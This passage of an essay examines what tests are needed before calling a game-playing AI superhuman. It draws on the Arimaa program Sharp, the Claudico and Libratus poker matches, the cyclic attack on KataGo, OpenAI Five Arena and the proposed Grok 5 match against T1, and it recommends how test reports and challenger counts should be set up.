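Both human wins came in the last three games, which would happen one time in 12 if two wins fell at random among nine games. The timing is at most a hint that the defenders were learning, and they may also have played differently once the match was lost. The 7–2 score is also limited evidence that Sharp was stronger. Its true win rate against these players could have been anywhere between about 40% and 97%, and a program only as strong as the defenders would win at least seven of nine games about 9%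 of the time. The screening games make luck a less plausible explanation, though not all the opponents there were as strong as the defenders.

Sharp's sudden improvement also limited how much the defenders could prepare. At two minutes a move, the 2014 version was rated 2172 in the public game room and the 2015 version 2487. A player who had practised enough to match the old version would expect to score only about 14% against the new one. The final stage of the computer championship began on 1 March, and Sharp won the Challenge on 18 April, so people probably had no more than seven weeks to study its final form. Wu told Harvard SEAS, his university's engineering school, that one of that year's experiments had by luck led to a huge improvement.

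After winning, Wu wrote that the victory had probably needed some luck, and that there was still "a small way to go" before a program was clearly dominant over the best people. He also thought that if both sides had a week for each move, a team of strong players would probably be the favourite against Sharp, even if Sharp had some human help. That much time would have let people study positions in far more detail than the match allowed.

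### Claudico and Libratus

Poker matches have to be much longer because luck has a large effect on each hand. Carnegie Mellon's two matches used heads-up no-limit hold'em, which is far too large for the exact calculation that showed how little anyone could win from Cepheus. Tuomas Sandholm's research group built the program for each match, and each program played four professional specialists at a casino in Pittsburgh. The chips had no cash value, but the professionals shared prize money.

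| | Claudico | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 24 April to 8 May 2015 | 11 to 30 January 2017 |
| Professionals | Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li, Jason Les | Dong Kim, Jason Les, Jimmy Chou, Daniel McAulay |
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Prize money | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Winning side and margin in chips | Professionals, by $732,713 | Libratus, by $1,766,250 |
| Margin per hand | 92 milliblinds | 147 milliblinds |

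The organisers reduced luck by dealing every hand twice. If Kim held two aces against the program's two kings, another professional in a separate room held the kings against the program's aces, with the same shared cards. A deal that favoured the human in one room therefore favoured the program in the other. Some luck remains, because the two hands can develop differently once the players start betting.

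In the 2017 Libratus match, the four professionals worked as a team. They met in the evenings to compare notes and discuss possible weaknesses, and tested their ideas the next day. Each played 30,000 hands, and the prize money depended on performance, which gave them a reason to keep looking for weaknesses. They had far more opportunity to learn than OG had in its two games against OpenAI Five. Kim and Les had also played Claudico, but that experience made no obvious difference. Against Libratus, Kim lost the least of the four, about $86,000 in chips, and Les lost the most, about $880,000.

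Carnegie Mellon called the Claudico match a statistical tie, because the professionals' lead fell short of the usual 95% standard. Noam Brown and Sandholm, writing in *Science* about Libratus, put its victory at 99.98% significance, with a *p*-value of 0.0002. That means the margin was about 3.7 times its standard error, and so the standard error was about 40 milliblinds a hand. If luck was about the same size in both matches, the standard error for Claudico's 80,000 hands was

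40 × √(120,000 / 80,000) ≈ 49 milliblinds

The professionals' margin of 92 milliblinds was therefore about 1.9 standard errors, just below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. The same margin over 120,000 hands would have been well above that threshold. The 2015 "tie" was thus fairly good evidence that the professionals were better, and a longer match could have settled the question.

A contest as short as one day of the Libratus match would have revealed little. The players completed about 6,000 hands a day, and the standard error for that many hands is nearly 180 milliblinds, which is more than Libratus's advantage. With the same advantage every day, Libratus would have finished behind on about one day in five.

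### Repairs overnight

Libratus updated its strategy during the match. Beforehand, it had computed a strategy for a simplified game with a limited choice of bet sizes. When a professional made some other bet early in a hand, Libratus treated it as one of the nearby sizes in that game. This could be a serious weakness, since a player who found a bet that Libratus handled badly could use it repeatedly. Later in the hand, Libratus computed a new strategy that accounted for the exact bets.

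The professionals' experiments with bet sizes also helped improve Libratus. After each day's play, an algorithm looked for sizes that they had used often and that were far from those in Libratus's strategy. A supercomputer then worked out proper responses to the most important of these, and Libratus used them from then on. Sandholm said the system repaired its top three weaknesses each night. Libratus did not try to learn and exploit the professionals' habits, which could have created new weaknesses in its play.

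Libratus was repaired each night, so both sides were adapting, and a discovery by the professionals could lose its value within days. The team that won ten games in a row against OpenAI Five didn't face this problem. The Libratus result applies to the program together with its nightly repairs, and doesn't show how well the version from the first morning would have done unchanged over the 20 days. That version might have lost more to the professionals' unusual bets, or its calculations during play might have been enough to protect it. A fair comparison would have required some of the professionals to play an unchanged copy of it throughout.

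The significance figure is also harder to interpret because the calculation treats the hands as independent and alike, although the professionals were learning and Libratus was improving. The figure is still strong evidence that Libratus's win over the whole match was not just luck. It does not show whether the professionals were catching up or falling further behind by the end, which would require comparing results from different days.

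### How much the opponents could discover

These contests are a much better test than a short match of whether skilled people can learn to beat a program. Players can lose at first, study the games and try again, so the final score reflects what they learned. In the Libratus match, they could also share ideas with equally skilled players. Its result is therefore much stronger evidence than a two-game exhibition, although it applies only to a program that was allowed to repair itself.

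Even 20 days may be too short to find some weaknesses. People used KataGo for three years, and nobody is known to have found the cyclic attack in that time. An Arimaa defender with a few weeks to study a new entrant could easily have missed something equally strange. So could the four poker professionals, since losing a few thousand hands to test an unlikely idea would have cost them part of their prize.

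The opponents also had limited help from computers. Arimaa developers could improve their own programs against the previous year's entrants, but had little time before the match to do so against the final version of a new one. Libratus's developers did not release it, so the professionals could play it only at the casino and had no copy to train an adversary program against. Such a program could have tried millions of unpromising ideas without losing prize money, and the professionals could then have learned the ones that worked.

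## What a superhuman claim asserts and how much testing it needs

Wang and colleagues called KataGo and similar programs superhuman in the title of their paper. A forum post explaining the same research is titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, although its writer accepts the team's results. The titles conflict because "superhuman" can mean several things, and a program can meet one standard while failing another.

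### Four claims

People have made four kinds of claim about the programs in these contests:

- The match claim: the program beat the best humans in a match.
- The average claim: the program wins on average against a large population of players.
- The adaptation claim: no human beats the program regularly, even after studying it.
- The exploitability claim: the program is so close to unexploitable that no opponent of any kind could gain much against it.

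A match claim describes games that have already happened, so the score is enough to prove it. Elon Musk's announcement about the 2017 Dota bot was a match claim, and so was DeepMind's first announcement about AlphaStar. Berner and colleagues made one about OpenAI Five's win over OG, but also treated the win as a demonstration of superhuman performance. Not everyone thinks a score proves anything more than the result. In early 2019 Korzekwa asked friends and colleagues how AlphaStar compared with the best humans, and got 20 usable answers. Some rated it below the best humans even though it had won ten of its eleven games against professionals.

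A claim that a system is superhuman on average usually rests on a rating. One reader of the Go post asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since it had used 100,000 visits per move rather than ten million. A commenter replied with the research team's estimates that KataGo passes the top-ranked human at about 128 search steps per move and is more than 500 Elo points ahead at 512. The commenter concluded that KataGo is strongly superhuman at 100,000, "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

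A high win rate against the public supports a weaker form of this claim. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games in the Arena, but OG might have won nearly as many against the same teams. Showing that a program has better average results than the best humans requires comparing its results with theirs against the same opponents.

The Go post refers to the adaptation claim. OpenAI raised the same issue when it opened the Arena to find out whether anyone could reliably beat its program, and N0tail predicted that his team could after 50 games. A reasonable threshold for beating a program "regularly" is winning more than half of the games played after a period of study. By that standard, the professional who won 20 or 30% of his practice games against the 2017 Dota bot was not beating it regularly.

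Bowling and colleagues made the exploitability claim for their poker program Cepheus, and called the game it plays essentially solved. The Go post used "solved" loosely, to mean that programs play a game better than any human, and at first described Go as "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone knows the result of perfect play. One suggested asking anyone who calls chess solved whether it is a draw or a win for White. The writer changed the title in response.

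The exploitability claim implies the adaptation claim, since if nobody can beat a strategy by much, no human can. But the exploitability claim doesn't imply that the program is better than people on average. Random play at rock-paper-scissors is unexploitable, but it only breaks even against a beginner. A good average result doesn't imply the adaptation claim either, as the example of KataGo shows.

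### The argument about Go programs

The reasoning behind *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* comes to this:

1. A program is superhuman at a game only if no human can beat it regularly, even after studying it.
2. Pelrine studied a weakness in the strongest Go programs and then beat them regularly.
3. His wins count, because he played the same game and chose every move himself.
4. The other top Go programs have the same weakness.
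5. So there are probably no superhuman Go programs.

The second premise was well supported when the post appeared in February 2023. Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot. The writer rated Pelrine a sixth-dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess, so he was an expert but not a professional. There is much less evidence about repaired versions, so the conclusion applies to the networks of 2022 and early 2023.

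Several separate programs misjudged rings of stones, so the fourth premise was also plausible. The "probably" in the title allows for programs that no one had tested.

Most of the disagreement is about the definition in the first premise. In its favour, the definition fits what people expect when they hear "superhuman". The writer recalls that after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, everyone agreed that human dominance of Go was over, despite Lee's win. Few of them would have expected an amateur to win 14 games out of 15 against a leading program seven years later. Against it, KataGo with plenty of search would almost certainly beat every human who played it in the ordinary way, which is important whether or not we call it superhuman.

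The argument refutes the adaptation claim if Pelrine's wins count, but it does not affect the average claim. Each objection below challenges either the wins or the standard.

### Do the wins count?

The adaptation claim is about who wins under the rules, and KataGo had trained to win under those rules. A human win therefore counts even if it does not look like good play, as with the ring that beat KataGo in Go or creep pulling in Dota. Pelrine does not have to be a better Go player than KataGo, and he plainly isn't. The post's writer says more generally that players win at chess or Go by knowing things their opponents don't.

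This objection is stronger when a win depends on something outside the game. A player who won by crashing the computer would show nothing about how well the program plays. The passing attack on KataGo is a borderline case because it works only under computer scoring. Anyone claiming superhuman play should therefore specify which rules the claim assumes.

Human champions also have weaknesses that opponents prepare for, so no player could meet a standard that disqualified anyone who lost to a prepared opponent. However, champions do much better against prepared opponents than KataGo did against Pelrine. Discussing MaNa's win over AlphaStar, Korzekwa argued that the best humans have too few obvious flaws to affect games regularly, and that professionals do not win tournament matches by getting an opponent to repeat the same obvious mistake. The Go post predicts that a machine could find flaws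 in Magnus Carlsen's chess, but that only another top grandmaster could exploit them.

Under the Elo formula, Pelrine's score of 14 out of 15 means he performed about 458 points above the bot (400 × log₁₀(14) ≈ 458), although his rank suggested he should be many hundreds of points below it. Leading human players don't seem to suffer similar upsets, but nobody has been able to train an adversary against a copy of one. Carlsen may have a strange weakness that no one has found, but his opponents have looked for one much harder than KataGo's users did in the bot.

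A third complaint is that the contest is lopsided because only the human can learn from earlier games. One commenter on the Go post expected that Carlsen would keep playing a refuted opening only if he had an answer to the refutation. KataGo had no such answer and made the same mistake in game after game.

That is a real difference between people and frozen programs, but it doesn't justify the claim. The developers released a fixed version, and a claim about that version has to hold whatever people learn about it. Developers who want credit for a program's ability to learn can include its updates in the test, as Libratus's developers did. The objection should still affect how we count wins. Ten straight wins over OpenAI Five with the same plan are evidence of one weakness that the winning team could exploit reliably, not ten separate weaknesses.

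Even a program that learns from its losses might remain vulnerable. Another commenter imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general. It loses to rings in the top left corner until it learns to play more cautiously there. The attacker then switches to the top right, and the network forgets the first corner while learning about the second, so the cycle could continue around the board indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues' nine-round defender forgot less than this imagined network, but it still lost to new rings.

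The remaining objection is that a machine found the attack. The post's writer replied that nobody can memorise a winning answer to every position, so the machine's games could help Pelrine only if he took from them an idea general enough to use in new positions. If a human trainer had taught him such an idea, everyone would call it a tactic. The writer thinks the simplicity of the trick matters more than its origin. If two silly opening moves somehow made Carlsen play at random, winning that way would not really be beating him, even if a person had thought of it. Pelrine's method was different because it took considerable skill at Go to carry out.

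This reply is convincing if the claim covers people who prepare however they like. A developer could instead make the narrower claim that nobody can learn to beat a program just by playing it. But that would do little to reassure someone who had bet money on KataGo, since an opponent could use a machine to prepare.

### How many challengers are enough?

Suppose that a share *q* of all possible challengers would find a way to win if they took part in a test. The chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success:

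*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*)

In OpenAI Five Arena, 29 of the 3,193 teams won at least once, so *q* is about 0.0091 and *n* is about 330. OpenAI could therefore have expected to see a human win after testing about a tenth of the teams that took part, but it would need far more challengers to see rarer successes.

| Share who would succeed | Challengers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
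| 1 in 110 (teams that won in the Arena) | 329 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 3,193 (the team that won ten in a row) | 9,564 |

The last row is the relevant one for the adaptation claim, because most of the Arena's winners won only once. If one team in 3,193 could learn to win reliably, an event of the Arena's size would have only a 63% chance of including one.

When every challenger fails, the same formula gives an upper limit on *q*. Three defenders lost their series to the Arimaa program Sharp, a result compatible with as many as 63% of similar players beating it. For the four professionals who lost to Libratus, the limit is 53%. But they shared ideas every evening, so they were closer to a single challenger, for whom the limit is 95%.

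The calculation assumes that challengers are a random sample of the people the claim is about, that they work separately, that *q* stays the same throughout the test, and that "success" means the same thing in the test as in the claim. The Arena met none of these conditions fully. Its teams were volunteers, they swapped advice on Reddit, and a team could succeed once by luck.

Even a perfect sample would measure *q* only under the conditions tested, which in the Arena were two or three games per team. With the same 7,257 games, OpenAI could have let 145 teams play 50 games each. If all 145 had failed to learn a winning method, fewer than about 2% of similar teams could be expected to learn one in 50 games. This limit is looser than a test of thousands of teams would give, but it would apply to teams that had practised for 50 games.

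KataGo shows a worse problem with the formula. If 10,000 strong players had tried and failed to find a reliable way of beating it before the attacks became public, the formula would have put *q* below 0.03%. That figure would have been useless once people had studied the adversary's games, because KataGo's opponents then knew something new. The formula works better for surgeons because one patient's complication doesn't normally make the next patient's more likely, whereas a single discovery in a game can raise everyone's chance of success.

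More players of the same kind might not have helped either. If finding the ring attack takes something like the adversary's million games, most of them full of moves that no sensible player would try, then *q* is practically zero for people playing by hand, and no feasible number of them will be enough. Adding one different kind of challenger, as the adversary was, can improve a test more than adding thousands of people who will all try roughly the same things.

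### The tests compared

The table covers the main tests. "Not reported" means that the published accounts used for these cases don't give the detail.

| Test | Games | Opponents | Did they know? | Did the program change? | Records or access | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 bot, invited players, 2017 | 30 | 6 leading players | Yes | Almost daily | Not reported | Not reported | Bot won 27 |
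| Dota 2 bot, public event, 2017 | Over 1,000 | Visitors, number not reported | Yes | Not reported | Play at the venue | 50 costumes | Visitors won all 50 |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | 10 | 2 professionals | Yes | New network each game | Not reported | Not reported | AlphaStar won 10 |
| OpenAI Five against OG, 2019 | 2 | World champions | Yes | Not reported | Little or no practice | Not reported | OpenAI Five won 2 |
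| OpenAI Five Arena, 2019 | 7,257 | 3,193 teams | Yes | No | Advice shared online | Place on a leaderboard | Humans won 42, including ten in a row by one team |
| AlphaStar Final on the ladder, 2019 | 90 | Ladder players | No | No | None | Ladder points | AlphaStar won 61 |
| KataGo in public use, 2019–2022 | Unknown | Amateurs and professionals | Yes | Old versions stayed available | Full copy of the program | None | No known regular winner |
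| Pelrine against a KataGo bot | 15 | 1 strong amateur | Yes | Not reported | The adversary's games | Not reported | Pelrine won 14 |
| Sharp, Arimaa, 2015 | 9 | 3 strong players | Yes | Not by hand | Past games | Not reported | Sharp won 7 |
| Libratus, poker, 2017 | 120,000 hands | 4 professionals | Yes | Every night | Notes from each day's play | Share of $200,000 | Libratus won by 147 milliblinds a hand |

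Most rows differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which condition matters most, but two comparisons are more useful. In Seattle, professionals and visitors played similar versions of one bot within a few days. The visitors were offered prizes for winning by any means, which helped by giving them a good reason to look for weaknesses, though there were also far more visitors than professionals. In Go, people had a full copy of KataGo for three years without finding a reliable way to beat it, then quickly learned one from the game records of the adversary program that had discovered it.

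Pelrine began with a known weakness. None of the other tests gave strong players all the main advantages at once: a fixed version to study, weeks of practice, a reward for winning by any means, and an adversary program to help them search for weaknesses. The programs would probably have worse records if they had played under all these conditions together.

### What a report should state

Several of these results are harder to interpret than they needed to be because the developer did not publish some basic fact about the test. A useful report would give the following:

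- The exact version and settings in each game, with any changes between games.
- Every result in order, including abandoned games and losses by versions that the developers had already replaced.
- How each opponent's results changed with practice, which a single total conceals.
- How the developers chose the opponents, how long these had practised and what they could study. A copy of the program is much more useful than a few replays, especially to someone who can train an adversary.
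- Whether the opponents knew that they were playing a program, and whether they could recognise the same one again.
- What opponents gained by winning, and what it cost them to experiment.
- Any differences in what the two sides could see and how fast they could act.

The last of these needs more than a single number. In MaNa's second game against AlphaStar, Korzekwa found that MaNa had the higher peak speed over five seconds, at 615 actions a minute against AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with precise commands to individual units. A developer who published only the two peaks would have made the program look slower than the human.

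The report should then claim only what its test supports. For the Arena, a clearer description than "superhuman" might be: "A fixed version of OpenAI Five, playing with 17 heroes, won 99.4% of 7,257 games against volunteer teams, which played it 2.3 times each on average. One team beat it ten times in a row."

### Cost and when to stop

How much testing a program needs depends on how people will use it. Someone who studies Go with KataGo needs it to judge ordinary positions better than a teacher would, so it is enough to show that the program is superhuman on average, though it helps to know that it can misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. A program that plays strangers for money needs much more testing, because its opponents can choose when to play, have a strong incentive to look for weaknesses, and may not report the ones they find.

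The cheapest test, which took 50 costumes and an evening at a venue already full of Dota players, was also one of the most productive. OpenAI learned of three ways to beat its bot. The poker match was far more expensive and took $200,000 in prizes and nearly three weeks of four professionals' time. The second attack on KataGo used 2,223 days on a V100 processor, which would cost about $53,000 at a hypothetical dollar an hour. Skilled researchers' time would add a good deal to that.

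Starting with an open event with prizes makes sense, because there is no point in training an adversary program if visitors can win by leading creeps around the map. Next, the developer can give a fixed version to a few strong players for several weeks and pay them for winning and for each new method they find. After that, the developer can train an adversary program, and should show its games to the strong players, since an attack that only a machine can carry out would not refute a claim about humans.

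A practised player can cast serious doubt on the adaptation claim by winning just five games in a row against a fixed version, because someone whose true win rate was half or less would do this at most about 3% of the time. The organisers have to announce beforehand which games will count. Otherwise a lucky run in a long series could look like a reliable method.

No amount of success proves the claim. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method for guessing how much a sample has missed, is one way to judge whether more testing is worthwhile. The chance that the next challenger will find a new method is roughly the number of methods that only one person has found, divided by the number of challengers. Suppose that 300 people have tested a program and found three ways to win, two of them discovered by only one person each. The chance that the next person will find a fourth is then about 2/300,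 or 0.7%. If nearly every successful challenger repeats a known method, more people of the same kind will probably add little. The estimate can't predict what a different kind of challenger would find, and it would have been close to zero before the first attack on KataGo.

The developer should decide in advance how much testing to do, divide it among several kinds of search, and publish the amount along with the result. Other people can then extend or refute a claim such as "Nobody found a reliable method of beating the system in 2,000 hours of paid play and one adversary run". If little depends on the answer, the developer can stop testing there, but should not claim that nobody can find such a method.

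### xAI's challenge to T1

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk announced that he wanted Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, to play the best human team at *League of Legends* in 2026. The game is much like Dota 2, with two teams of five. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Grok was to learn it by reading and experimenting. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted. A co-founder of Riot Games, which publishes the game, replied "Let's Discuss" (Sheep Esports, 2025).

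Musk set two conditions, quoted in GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*. Grok could see the monitor only through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and it could not react or click faster than a human. These conditions address the complaints about the 2017 Dota bot and AlphaStar. In his 2019 survey, Korzekwa asked when a StarCraft program would be clearly better than the best humans under similar limits, and the median guess was two years.

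Lee Sang-hyeok (Faker), T1's star player, also cares about equal conditions. He discussed the match on Korean television with Lee Sedol, who thought people would struggle against an AI without such limits. Faker said humans would hardly ever land an attack on a program that could react instantly, according to 楊, in *Faker有望對決馬斯克AI！「人類直覺」會是重要武器*. Faker was unsure when the technology would be ready.

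Grok 5 missed its expected launch in the first quarter of 2026, a date given in Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025). International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported in April 2026 that the match still had no date. Players were sharing rumours that unusually successful accounts on the Korean server belonged to an AI in training, but xAI had not confirmed this. On 10 November 2026, Musk was still describing Grok 5 as a future model and predicted that it would overtake a rival within "2 or 3 months", according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). That would be early 2027, so a match against Grok 5 in 2026 had become unlikely.

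Neither of Musk's conditions covers repeated play. The announcements don't specify the number of games, whether T1 could practise against Grok beforehand, or whether Grok would stay the same between games. If Grok won a best-of-five match 3–0, T1 might still have up to a 63% chance of winning each game. A month's practice against a fixed version of Grok would be a much better test of what T1 could learn, and xAI could offer it without changing either condition.
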